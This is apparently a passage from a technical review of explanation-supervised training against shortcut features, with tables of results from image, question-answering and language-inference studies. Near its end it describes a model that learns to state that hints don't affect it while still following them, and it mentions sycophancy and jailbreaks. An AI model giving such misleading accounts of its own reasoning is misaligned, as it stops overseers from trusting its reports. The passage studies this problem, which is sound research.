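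Dembinsky and colleagues subtract accuracy on shortcut-only images from accuracy on core-only images. A model that names 80% of objects correctly on a blank background and gets 30% right from the shortcut alone scores 50 percentage points. The score can rise because the first accuracy goes up or because the second goes down, so both need reporting. The test images also differ from ordinary ones, so a model might answer from a shortcut patch when the image contains nothing else but ignore the patch when an object is present.

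### Why an attribution cannot check the training that lowered it

After training has directly lowered the gradient on the patch, a low gradient there is weak evidence that the model ignores the patch, although looking at the attributions would be easier.

Suppose that, after such training, the gradient on the patch is low in 95% of the models that ignore the patch and in 90% of the models that still use it. Finding a low gradient then multiplies the odds that a model ignores the patch by only $0.95/0.90\approx1.06$.

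Heo and colleagues give a real example from images in which one half shows a digit and the other half has a colour that reveals the label. The median gradient on the coloured half was 0.0023 for their best model with a gradient penalty and 6.7 for their best model with interval bounds (IBP-Ex), nearly 3,000 times as large. Yet the two models had almost the same worst-group accuracy, 46.2% for the penalty and 47.6% for IBP-Ex. Dividing the gradient on the coloured half by the gradient on the digit reverses the order, with median ratios of 0.26 for the penalty and 0.05 for IBP-Ex, because the penalty had also shrunk the model's response to the digit.

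The same problem affects invariance training. A model trained on thousands of images whose marked features were filled with grey will probably do well on a test that uses the same fill, so a fair test should change those features in a way that wasn't used in training.

### Garments on photographs

Dembinsky and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, using images they built so that they could control the shortcut. Each image shows a greyscale garment from Fashion-MNIST on a colour photograph from CIFAR-10. Both are standard image datasets with ten classes. The task is to identify the garment, whose size, angle and position are random.

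The shortcut is a coloured square in the corner, the subject of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole image. In each version, it matches the garment's class with probability 0.5, 0.8 or 0.95, compared with 0.1 by chance. Each training set has 20,000 images. One test set of 5,000 images keeps the same match rate, and another assigns the shortcut at random.

The experiments compare four training objectives on two models, a ResNet18 (a common convolutional network) trained from scratch and a pretrained vision transformer (ViT). Two of the objectives alter the input. Sufficiency trains the model to predict the right label from the garment alone, and Uncertainty trains it to give every class equal probability when the garment is missing. The other two constrain the input gradient. One penalises the gradient outside the garment, and the other aligns the whole gradient map with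 the garment's mask. The results are medians over five runs for each objective and weight.

When the shortcut was separable from the garment, Sufficiency raised accuracy on the random-shortcut test by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, while the attribution terms raised it by at most 1.6. The attribution terms did better on plausibility, raising the share of attribution that falls on the garment by up to 14 points on average. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a similar result from Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), who found that better-placed attributions do not necessarily improve accuracy on shifted data.

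No objective helped much when there was no shortcut or the shortcut's match rate was low. The clearest gains came at high match rates, where the ordinary network relied on the shortcut most. Accuracy often fell on the test set that kept the shortcut, as expected for a model that no longer relies on it.

Sufficiency's success is a little surprising, because a model can satisfy the objective and still use the shortcut. The design of the data may explain it. Even at a match rate of 0.95, the shortcut indicates the wrong class in about 1,000 of the 20,000 training images. Once a network can recognise garments, it can lower the ordinary loss by relying on them instead of the shortcut. The ISIC photographs contain no such conflicts, since a patch never appears beside a malignant lesion, so Sufficiency might help less there.

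Dembinsky and colleagues say in their main text that they chose the weight $\lambda$ by accuracy on the random-shortcut test set, but their appendix describes choosing it on validation data. If they used the test set, each gain is the best of five attempts and therefore somewhat inflated. This applies to every objective, so it affects the sizes of the gains more than their order.

### Did the models stop using the shortcut?

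On the core-only and shortcut-only images, the ordinary ResNet18 relied mainly on the coloured square at every match rate, even 0.5. When the shortcut was a background or a colour cast, it dominated only as the match rate rose.

Sufficiency produced the most reliable shift towards the garment, especially for squares and for backgrounds with a high match rate. But its core-only test images, like its extra training images, show a garment on a background of the average colour, so part of the rise in core-only accuracy may come from familiarity with this format. This problem does not affect the fall in shortcut-only accuracy or the gain on the random-shortcut test.

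Uncertainty has the opposite advantage, since it trains the model directly on images without a garment. It lowered shortcut-only accuracy in some settings, but often lowered core-only accuracy too, and rarely improved robustness. The attribution terms made some models rely more on the garment, but less consistently than Sufficiency did.

Sufficiency's gains were weaker and less regular on the colour cast, which also tints the garment, than on the other shortcuts. The attribution terms became more competitive there, but they never matched Sufficiency's best results on the other shortcuts. The invariance view predicts this for an objective that changes only the background. The ViT results supported the same conclusions, though the ViT started out stronger and had less room to improve.

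### Better behaviour with less faithful explanations

Dembinsky and colleagues also tested whether explanations of the trained models were faithful. Their test replaces 5% of the pixels at a time and records whether the predicted class stays the same. It runs once from the highest attribution to the lowest and once in reverse. If an explanation is faithful, the prediction should change early in the first run and late in the second. The score sums the differences between the two runs across all steps, giving early steps more weight. With 20 steps, the tenth counts about a sixth as much as the first.

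Sufficiency often lowered the faithfulness score for ResNet18. With backgrounds at a match rate of 0.95, it improved accuracy and reliance, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods. On images with coloured squares at the same match rate, combining all four objectives made the model more accurate, increased its reliance on the garment and made its explanations more plausible, but also lowered its faithfulness score.

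Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the explanations towards the garment more than it shifted the model itself. Alternatively, the score may be higher for models that rely on small shortcuts. If a network relies on one coloured square, a map that highlights the square scores very high, because replacing a few pixels changes the prediction. A network that uses the whole garment may keep its prediction until more pixels are replaced, even if the map is accurate. In either case, a fall in this score is not evidence that a model still uses the shortcut.

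### Perturbations against gradient penalties

Dembinsky and colleagues did not include the worst-case training of Heo and colleagues, who compared it with attribution penalties on four datasets:

- Decoy-MNIST has a digit in one half of each image and a label-revealing colour in the other, and the halves sometimes swap places. In the test images, the colour matches a different label.
- The plant dataset contains photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. Ordinary classifiers use the nutrient solution behind the leaf, so the test images have an average colour in place of the background.
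- ISIC is the collection of skin photographs.
- Salient-ImageNet consists of everyday photographs in which people have approved masks for the core and irrelevant regions. Heo and colleagues used six of its classes, with around 600 examples.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for the first three and relative core sensitivity for the last.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Plant | ISIC | Salient-ImageNet |
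|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | – |
| Noise (Avg-Ex) | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – |
| Worst-case search (PGD-Ex) | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| Interval bounds (IBP-Ex) | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – |

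On the plant images, the worst-case search beat the gradient penalty by 10 points, with little variation between runs. The evidence on ISIC is weaker, because the difference was only 4.2 points and the standard deviations over three runs were 4.3 for the search and 7.4 for the penalty. On Decoy-MNIST, the search did better on the worst group, but the penalty had higher average accuracy (72.5% against 67.6%).

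Adding noise made no difference on ISIC and left Decoy-MNIST at only 19.5%, but it gained almost 10 points on the plant images. Heo and colleagues suspect that the cues in the nutrient solution are unstable enough for simple noise to destroy them. In Decoy-MNIST, by contrast, the colour covers half the image, and every pixel repeats the same information.

The contextual decomposition penalty did much worse than in Rieger and colleagues' original work. The two studies used different metrics, and the original started from a pretrained network, so this may be a poor test of the method.

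### How large the changes need to be

The best evidence for the role of the replacement set is in an appendix, where Heo and colleagues vary $\kappa$, the largest change that the search may make to a marked pixel. The worst-group accuracies on Decoy-MNIST were:

| $\kappa$ | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 15.4 | 13.6 | 40.1 | 52.8 | 51.4 | 58.6 | 42.6 |
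| Search with gradient penalty ($\lambda=1$) | 40.1 | 30.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 86.3 |

Requiring the right answer under small colour changes barely helped. Results improved only when the search could make large changes, which fits the argument that a replacement set has to cover the values the shortcut takes.

The second row complicates the conclusion that perturbations work better than attributions. Neither method got far beyond 50% alone, but together they reached about 95%. Reducing the penalty's weight to 0.0001 at $\kappa=3$ lowered the result to 57.2%, so both parts were necessary. Even penalties that did little on their own helped the search. Contextual decomposition scored 10.0% alone but raised the search's score from 51.4% to 64.2%, and an integrated-gradients penalty raised it to 62.1%.

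The combination's gain in accuracy is real, because the test changes the colours directly and does not depend on what the search found. This independence matters because the penalty flattens the function at the training images, where the search starts, so the search might get stuck there and miss harmful changes.

Heo and colleagues explain the gain using the two gradient measurements above. The penalty suppressed both the colour and the digit, while interval bounds preserved the digit but did not fully suppress the colour. Combining them avoided both problems. They also write that combined methods outperform their component methods on every dataset, but in the table, adding the penalty to the search lowered worst-group accuracy on the plant images from 78.5% to 76.7%. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

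### What worst-group accuracy hid

Another experiment on ISIC measures reliance more directly. Heo and colleagues filled the patches in photographs of benign lesions with a skin-like colour. For the classifier trained with the worst-case search, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2%. The lesions were still benign, so the edit turned at least 36.8% of the answers from right to wrong. With interval bounds, accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. Adding a gradient penalty to the bounds gave almost the same accuracy after the edit, 82.5%.

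Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 17 points for the first two methods. Still, the search and the interval bounds had nearly identical worst-group accuracies, 64.4% and 64.2%, while their average responses to removing the patch differed by a factor of two. Heo and colleagues give no figures for the gradient penalty or ordinary training, so the experiment can't show which kind of constraint works better. It does show that models trained against perturbations still relied considerably on the patch.

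The accuracies by group raise another doubt:

| Training | Benign, no patch | Benign, patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 |
| PGD-Ex | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 |
| PGD-Ex with gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 |

Every method did better on benign lesions without a patch and worse on malignant ones. A classifier that merely became more likely to predict "benign" would produce the same pattern, even if it used the patch as before. The gap between benign lesions with and without a patch shrank less with the perturbation search, from 40.6 points to 33.6, than with contextual decomposition, which reduced it to 26.8. The search's advantage on this dataset is that it lost only 8 points on malignant lesions, while the gradient penalty lost 16.

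### Penalising gradients over a region

Ghitu and colleagues tested R4, which penalises gradients throughout a region around each training point, on six datasets. Three were ISIC, the plant images and Salient-ImageNet. They built the other three by adding a shortcut to existing data:

- Their Decoy-MNIST has a small grey square in one corner of each digit image, and the shade reveals the digit.
- Decoy DERM has a coloured square in the corner of skin images.
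- Decoy IMDB consists of film reviews. Each positive training review begins with the word "spielberg" and each negative one with "jonah". In the test reviews, one of the two words appears at random, in a random position.

The columns again give worst-group accuracy, except for relative core sensitivity on Salient-ImageNet.

| Training | Decoy-MNIST | Decoy DERM | Decoy IMDB | ISIC | Plant | Salient-ImageNet |
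|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 0.1 | 51.7 | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 64.7 | 63.0 | 64.8 | 51.6 |
| IBP-Ex | 83.7 | 67.5 | – | 69.6 | 72.4 | – |
| IBP-Ex with gradient penalty | 88.1 | 70.1 | – | 70.9 | 76.0 | – |
| Rand-R4 | 88.9 | 69.5 | 74.0 | 78.2 | 66.5 | 62.4 |
| Adv-R4 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 83.0 | 66.7 | 79.2 | 68.5 |
| Cert-R4 | 94.7 | 78.1 | – | 71.5 | 82.3 | – |

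These scores are not comparable with those of Heo and colleagues. Ordinary training averaged 63.9% on this version of Decoy-MNIST and 15.1% on theirs, because a small corner square is a much weaker shortcut than a colour that fills half the image. Heo and colleagues had changed the older version because every method did equally well on it. Both papers took their ISIC photographs from the same collection but used different networks.

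In the table, the ordinary gradient penalty and interval bounds perform about equally on the two artificial image sets. Interval bounds do better on ISIC and the plant images, but with standard deviations of 11.7 and 21.2 points. These results therefore give little support to the claim that constraining outputs works better than constraining attributions.

A version of R4 has the highest worst-group score on every dataset. R4 penalizes attributions, but a small gradient throughout a region also limits how much the output can change there. This result is consistent with the view that a constraint works by restricting the input-output map, and it suggests that the constraint does not have to apply to the outputs directly.

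Ghitu and colleagues tested interval bounds but left out a strong competitor, the worst-case search, which had the best results on ISIC and Salient-ImageNet in the earlier paper when combined with a gradient penalty. On Salient-ImageNet and the film reviews, they compared R4 only with ordinary training, the gradient penalty and a variant that averages gradients over noisy inputs. The results on the reviews show that the approach can work for text, although the standard deviation for Adv-R4 was 12.3 points.

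The paper also compares how much the gradients can vary on the marked features with how much they can vary on the core features. On Decoy DERM, the ratio was 0.003 for Cert-R4 and 0.785 for interval bounds with a gradient penalty. But Cert-R4's training reduces almost exactly this variation, so the ratio has the same weakness as any attribution that training has optimised, and the accuracies are better evidence.

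### Fewer masks and wrong masks

Drawing masks takes a lot of work, so Ghitu and colleagues also trained with masks for only some of the images. On Decoy-MNIST, worst-group accuracy fell quickly for the gradient penalty and interval bounds as masks became scarcer. Cert-R4's accuracy hardly changed until there were no masks. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that masks on 20% of the examples can be enough.

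This experiment's design makes the comparison hard to interpret. Ghitu and colleagues reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of images with masks. The older methods depend heavily on weight decay, so their decline could come from the weaker smoothing. Cert-R4 may have avoided this decline because it used no weight decay.

They also corrupted the masks. Enlarging the masks did the most harm, because they then covered part of the core features. Shifting or misplacing them did less harm, though it still had an effect on Decoy DERM, where the squares are larger. Shrinking them had almost no effect on R4.

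That last result is unexpected if training enforces only what the masks require. A shrunken mask leaves some of the square's pixels unmarked, and these have the same colour as the marked ones, so a model could use them without penalty. Perhaps the constraint spreads to neighbouring pixels, or a smaller area of colour is harder to learn from. Ghitu and colleagues do not test either explanation. They advise putting mask quality before quantity.

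### When the attribution penalty did better

Ying and colleagues found the opposite ranking for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. They used one dataset of computer-generated scenes with exact masks, CLEVR-XAI, and two of real photographs, GQA and VQA-HAT. VQA-HAT's annotations record which parts of a blurred picture people chose to sharpen when answering.

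The table shows the results on CLEVR-XAI for a model trained from scratch. "Shifted accuracy" is accuracy on a test set with a different mix of questions. "Same answer" is how often the model keeps the answer it gave from the core features alone when a random selection of marked features is restored to the image.

| Training | Shifted accuracy | Same answer | Accuracy from core features alone |
|---|---|---|---|
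| Ordinary | 36.8 | 77.9 | 48.8 |
| Output comparison (Inv-DA) | 35.9 | 93.1 | 72.5 |
| Attribution penalty | 38.9 | 76.3 | 45.3 |
| Alignment with human attributions | 41.6 | 79.5 | 61.2 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 86.6 | 10.8 |
| Sufficiency, random features | 39.1 | 92.6 | 73.6 |
| Sufficiency, human annotations | 40.9 | 90.8 | 76.9 |
| All four terms (VisFIS) | 43.8 | 91.7 | 76.7 |

The attribution penalty gave three points higher accuracy on shifted data than the output comparison. But only the output comparison made the answers much less dependent on the marked features. The invariance view roughly predicts this difference in reliance, but the method that reduced reliance more was the less accurate one.

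The way they built the shifted test set probably explains part of this. They grouped questions by their first few words, then divided each group unevenly between the two sides of the split. This changes how common each kind of question is and which answers are likely for it. The shortcut doesn't involve irrelevant objects in the picture, so a model gains little on this test by ignoring them.

The "same answer" score also has weaknesses. Sufficiency with randomly chosen features uses no human annotations, yet it scores almost as high as the output comparison. Both methods train on pictures with missing objects, and much of the improvement may come from the model adapting to the fill-in value. Uncertainty training also beats ordinary training on this score, although that model gets only 10.8% of answers right from the core features. It may have learned to treat any picture with many missing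 objects as uninformative.

Alignment had the largest single effect on shifted accuracy, a gain of 4.8 points. This conflicts with the garment experiments, where attribution terms produced only small gains. The features in the alignment study are whole objects rather than pixels, so gradients may better indicate which features matter, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to tell whether this explains the conflict.

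### Combined objectives and random annotations

The four terms of VisFIS together raised accuracy on shifted data by 7.0 points. Their separate gains of 4.8, 4.1, 2.1 and 1.5 points add up to 12.5, so their effects overlapped considerably even in the original experiment, though the model with all four terms was still the best.

Dembinsky and colleagues reproduced this pattern only in some cases. Their combined objective improved some of the results for coloured squares, but it often lost the gains of the best single term and reduced accuracy more on data that kept the shortcut. They caution that they tuned each weight separately rather than jointly. Ying and colleagues did the same in their ablation, so separate tuning alone does not explain the difference.

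It is also unclear whether human annotations cause the gains. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) examined earlier methods for visual question answering and, as Ying and colleagues report, found that the improvements persisted with random annotations. A penalty can therefore work as general regularisation, without carrying any information about which features matter.

Ying and colleagues repeated this check on their own method, VisFIS. With random annotations, it scored 33.3% on the shifted CLEVR-XAI questions, 10.5 points below its result with human annotations and 3.5 below ordinary training. It also fell below ordinary training on both sets of photographs. The content of the annotations therefore mattered for the full method, but it mattered less for Sufficiency, where hiding random features gave 2.3 of the 4.1 points gained with human annotations.

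### Does better reasoning predict better accuracy?

One would expect a model that relies on the right features to do better on data that has shifted from what it was trained on. Ying and colleagues tested this across a large set of models by comparing how well different measurements on familiar data predicted accuracy on shifted data.

Across models, the correlation between plausibility and test accuracy was only 0.14, with an uncertainty of 0.19. For individual answers, plausibility predicted correctness when the explanation was also faithful. Among faithful explanations, maximally plausible ones accompanied a correct answer about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for minimally plausible ones. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relation to accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't show whether making a faithful explanation more plausible would improve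 the answer.

Measures of behaviour did no better. Ordinary accuracy on familiar data correlated at 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data. Adding the "same answer" score, accuracy from the core features and confidence without them lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852 on held-out models. The "same answer" score alone reached only 0.157. Ying and colleagues conclude that they cannot recommend these measures as predictors of generalisation. However, their shift changed the mix of questions, not the irrelevant objects. A measure of reliance on those objects could still predict accuracy on data where the objects are the shortcut.

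## What if the explanation is an attention map or written text?

People who explain a decision about a text usually highlight words or write a sentence. Researchers have trained language models on both, by steering the model's attention towards the highlighted words or teaching it to write the sentence. Neither method requires the prediction to stay the same when a shortcut changes, yet several papers report more robust models. These results are the most direct challenge to the claim that explanation supervision works only by restricting the input-output map.

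### Steering attention

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, studied a task in which a model is given two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. For example, the premise "Wet brown dog swims towards camera" contradicts the hypothesis "A dog is sleeping in his bed".

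SNLI, the standard dataset for this task, contains a shortcut that lets a model get many examples right from the hypothesis alone. Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) found in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that the words "sleeping", "nobody" and "cat" occur with the contradiction label far more often than by chance.

Stacey and colleagues used BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters. BERT puts a summary token at the start of the input and classifies from that token's final vector. To compute the vector, each of twelve "heads" in the last layer uses its own attention weights to average over all the tokens. An annotator explained the example above with "A dog cannot be sleeping while he swims". Four tokens in the two sentences match words in this explanation ("dog" appears twice), so each gets a target weight $d_i$ of 1/4 and the rest get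 zero. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i\big(a_{hi}-d_i\big)^2$$

where $a_{hi}$ is the attention that head $h$ gives to token $i$, and $H$ is the number of supervised heads. Three heads worked best.

The table shows average accuracy over 25 runs. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of the ordinary model's errors that disappeared.

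| Test set | Ordinary | Attention supervised | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | 3.9% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.36 | 80.15 | 3.8% |
| MNLI, matched | 72.28 | 73.19 | 3.3% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.52 | 73.36 | 3.1% |
| HANS | 56.83 | 58.42 | 3.7% |
| ANLI | 31.81 | 31.41 | −0.6% |

SNLI-hard contains the test examples that a model reading only the hypothesis gets wrong. Accuracy on it rises by 0.79 points, twice the gain on the full test set. Stacey and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations help most on the hardest examples, but the ordinary model also makes twice as many errors on SNLI-hard. The proportional reduction in errors is almost the same on every test set except ANLI, as it would be if the model had become a little better at the task overall. So these accuracies are weak evidence that it relies less on the shortcut.

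The content of the explanations did matter. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled the target weights within each sentence, accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, to 89.50% on SNLI and 78.84% on SNLI-hard. If the explanations helped only through regularisation, it would not matter which words received the weight.

### Why attention weights restrict the function only partly

For a single head, and leaving out some details, the summary token's new vector is

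$$z=h_0+\sum_i a_i\,V h_i$$

where $h_0$ is its old vector, $h_i$ is the vector at token $i$ and $V$ is a learned matrix. By the last layer, each $h_i$ already contains information from the other tokens. Suppose a supervised head puts all its attention on "swims". An earlier layer may have copied the fact that the hypothesis contains "sleeping" into the vector at "swims". It may also have copied it into $h_0$, which reaches $z$ without any attention weight. The nine unsupervised heads provide further paths. A flexible enough network can therefore match the attention targets perfectly and still answer from the hypothesis alone.

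The targets do not even discourage attention to "sleeping", since the annotator reasonably used that word: the correct answer depends on it. The model errs by neglecting the premise, and requiring it to ignore "sleeping" would not correct that. It needs to become more sensitive to the premise. This would restrict the input-output map, but it is not an invariance requirement.

Training did shift the network in this direction. In the layer below the supervised one, the share of the summary token's attention that went to the premise rose from 31.1% to 54.8%, although the loss was not applied to that layer. The gradient of the attention loss also changes the earlier layers, which the prediction also depends on, much as an explanation head's loss changes a shared encoder.

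### Answer first, explanation afterwards

A language model can write its explanation before or after its answer, and the order determines whether the explanation can affect the answer. Let $a$ be the answer and $e$ the text of the explanation. A model that answers first learns the two factors in

$$p(a,e\mid x)=p(a\mid x)\;p(e\mid x,a)$$

The answer depends only on the first factor, so cutting off the output after the answer would leave every prediction the same. The explanation can change predictions only during training, by changing weights that both factors share, as in the earlier shared-encoder case.

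Ross, Peters and Marasović tested this order on six models with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained each model on between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI examples, or on up to 7,598 commonsense questions. Besides the usual test sets, they built a "hard" subset of examples in which words associated with one answer appear with another. For example, a question is hard if a wrong option contains a word that usually appears in correct options.

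BART-large, one of the bigger models, is the best case. The table gives its accuracy after training on 1,000 SNLI examples and the change from adding explanations, averaged over five runs.

| Test set | No explanations | Human explanations | Shuffled explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SNLI test set | 84.62 | +1.05 | −0.59 |
| Edited examples (CAD) | 71.20 | +1.75 | −2.11 |
| HANS | 50.18 | +0.44 | +0.86 |
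| Hypothesis-only model fails | 73.68 | +1.56 | −1.81 |
| Hard subset | 73.82 | +2.04 | −2.51 |

The gains are larger on most of the robustness tests than on the full test set, and they depend on each explanation fitting its example. But the evidence is thin, because the hard subset has 333 examples and a two-point gain is about seven more correct answers.

With more training data, the effect often reversed. Explanations made most of the models less robust on SNLI by several measures and more dependent on the misleading words. On the commonsense questions, the effect depended on the type of explanation. Explaining why the right option was right raised BART-large's accuracy on the hard subset by 2.2 points, while explaining why the other options were wrong lowered it by 3.7.

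One would expect a side effect of the shared weights to produce this mix of gains and losses. Larger models within a family tended to benefit more, so the trade-off could differ in current models, which are far bigger.

### Explanation first, answer afterwards

If the model writes the explanation first, the text becomes an input to the answer:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_e p(e\mid x)\;p(a\mid x,e)$$

As in the CAGE design, the model still sees $x$, so a shortcut can act through the explanation or directly on the answer. Let $x'$ be a version of the input with a different value of the shortcut. A short calculation gives

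$$|p(a\mid x)-p(a\mid x')|\le \tfrac12\sum_e|p(e\mid x)-p(e\mid x')|+\max_e|p(a\mid x,e)-p(a\mid x',e)|$$

The first term measures how much the explanation changes, and the second measures the direct effect on the answer. If they are 0.10 and 0.05, the answer's probability changes by at most 0.15. Training on explanations could reduce both terms, but it doesn't guarantee that either will be small.

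Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) tested this order in *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, using GPT-3 Davinci, a model with 175 billion parameters. They selected training sets of 1,000 examples in which a meaningless cue matched the label perfectly. When the cue was length, for instance, every offensive social media post might be long and every inoffensive one short. The other cues were a present-tense verb, a plural noun, and membership of a cluster of similar texts. The test sets were not selected this way.

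The table gives averages over these four cues. "Correlation" is the correlation between the model's predictions and the cue on the test data.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, explained | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREAK (checking facts) | 69.1 | 79.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| e-SNLI (inference) | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| SBIC (offensive posts) | 68.4 | 70.8 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
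| ComVE (plausible sentences) | 91.9 | 91.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

For SBIC, the printed average for the correlation with explanations is 0.161, but the four cues listed average 0.287, so the improvement is smaller than the printed average suggests.

The gains on CREAK and e-SNLI are too large to dismiss, but individual results seem noisy. Ordinary training on e-SNLI with the present-tense cue scored 76.0% in the main results and 85.8% in a later experiment. When there was no cue, explanations lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 4.0 points on three of the four datasets. For one cue on e-SNLI, explanations helped only when the cue's correlation with the label was above 0.8.

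A written explanation can weaken a model's reliance on a cue that predicts every training label, because it gives the model a second perfect predictor. During training, the model receives the human explanation before it has to produce the answer, and "This post implies that women are not competent" almost gives away the label "offensive". Suppose the answer is a weighted sum of the cue, coded as $\pm1$, and the verdict implied by the explanation, coded as $\pm2$ because the words make it easy to detect. The weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit training labels of $\pm1$ are 0.2 for the cue and 0.4 for the verdict. The verdict then contributes 0.8 of the total and outweighs the cue whenever they disagree.

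At test time, the model writes the explanation itself, and the cue can influence what it writes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that this influence is limited, because it is much harder to produce correct explanations from spurious correlations than correct labels. For example, a model might guess "offensive" from the length of a post, but it can't work out from the length what the post implies about women.

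### Irrelevant explanations and swapped ones

Ludan and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on explanations taken from other examples with the same label. This still raised accuracy by 2.85 points on average, compared with 10.25 for the proper explanations. Ludan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant text may distract the model from the cue. Alternatively, the swapped explanations may still reveal the label, since each comes from an example that shares it. The model could learn to read its answer from the explanation, but at test time the post would give it little basis for choosing the right kind of explanation.

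The model depended on the cues more with irrelevant explanations than with proper ones, even though the average correlation is lower for irrelevant explanations. On CREAK, the averages are 0.12 for irrelevant explanations and 0.25 for proper ones, but one of the three values behind the 0.12 is negative ($-0.43$) and cancels much of the other two. Ignoring signs raises the 0.12 to 0.40. On e-SNLI, it raises the average for irrelevant explanations from 0.13 to 0.34, compared with 0.19 for proper ones.

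Swapping the explanation at test time can show whether a model uses it. *LIREx* (2020) did this with a classifier that receives both sentences of an SNLI example and a generated explanation. When the explanations came from a generator that used labels, choosing one at random instead of the best one lowered accuracy from 91.59% to 85.97%, so the classifier's answers clearly can depend on the explanation. With a generator that did not use labels, accuracy fell only from 92.15% to 91.84%, probably because even the randomly chosen explanations were relevant.

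That dependence does not guarantee robustness. When Stacey and colleagues rebuilt the *LIREx* system with BERT, it gained 1.02 points on SNLI but lost 0.85 on MNLI, and its accuracy on SNLI-hard barely changed. It had four times as many parameters as their own model. Both LIREx and GPT-3 explain before they answer, so the order of answer and explanation cannot account for the difference between their results. Model size and the strength of the cue are more likely reasons. The average gain in accuracy was 1.8 points with GPT-3 Ada, the smallest version, compared with 6.9 with Davinci.

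### Explanations that follow behaviour

If the explanation and the answer share so many weights, training one might always change the other. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied this connection by training models to describe what their answers rely on. In one task, the model answers a multiple-choice question that includes a hint such as "Hint: A", then predicts how its answer would change without the hint.

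They started with Qwen3-8B, an openly available language model, and recorded its answers with and without the hint. The training explanations described this original behaviour. The loss had a second term that kept the new model's answers close to the original ones:

$$\mathcal L=-\log p_\theta(e\mid q)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{0}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $q$ is the question about the hint, $e$ is the correct explanation for the original model, and $p_0$ is the original model's distribution over answers. The second term constrains outputs, but it is almost the opposite of an invariance requirement. If the original model followed the hint, training encourages the new one to keep following it. A model can therefore learn to report its reliance on the hint accurately while still relying on it.

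The model's behaviour still drifted a little during training, so for some questions the correct explanation of the new model differed from that of the original. In 79% of these cases, the new model's explanation matched its own behaviour, which is surprising because the training explanations never described the new behaviour. The rate was 82% for moral judgements of people's stories and 63% for decisions about refusing a request.

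Without the second term, the answers drifted further, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the new one. So training on explanations alone changes behaviour, but the loss does not specify whether the model should follow hints more or less.

An experiment on the network's internals gives a reason to expect such side effects. Guo and colleagues copied activations, the network's intermediate values, from one question to another at each layer and token, and measured the effects on the answer and the explanation. Across positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model with the second term and 0.53 in the one without it. Where the answer and the explanation depend on the same activations, a change to one can easily affect the other.

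The clearest evidence of coupling is that training a model's behaviour can change its explanations. Guo and colleagues taught a model answers to nonsense questions without any explanations, and it described its own behaviour on those questions with 90.5% accuracy. They also replaced Qwen's explanations with those of a Llama model, although the two models' explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. The new model's behaviour matched Llama's about 55% of the time, whatever the proportion of Llama's explanations. Because the second term kept the new model's answers near Qwen's, this result shows that a constraint on the outputs can override what the explanations imply, but it does not rule out an effect of explanations on unconstrained behaviour.

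Training a model to say that hints don't affect its answers is therefore not a reliable way to stop it from following them. The model might stop, or it might learn to produce the statement and keep following hints.

### Requiring the same answer directly

One can also write the invariance requirement for text explicitly. Hate-speech classifiers, for example, often treat the name of a group as a sign of hate, because such names are frequent in hateful training posts. Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, penalised the influence of these names on the classifier's score. In its simplest form, such a penalty compares the score with and without the name:

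$$\lambda\sum_{w}\big(f(x)-f(x_{\setminus w})\big)^2$$

where $x_{\setminus w}$ is the post with the group name $w$ deleted. This is an occlusion penalty. If deleting any name changes the score by at most $\eta$, replacing one group's name with another's in the same post changes it by at most $2\eta$.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two requirements of this kind on language models that write free text. They paired each clean prompt with a version that contains an irrelevant cue, such as a user's remark that they like a wrong answer, which may invite sycophancy (changing one's answer to suit the user). Much as with a mask, a person judges that the cue should not matter, and the prompts with added cues form the replacement set.

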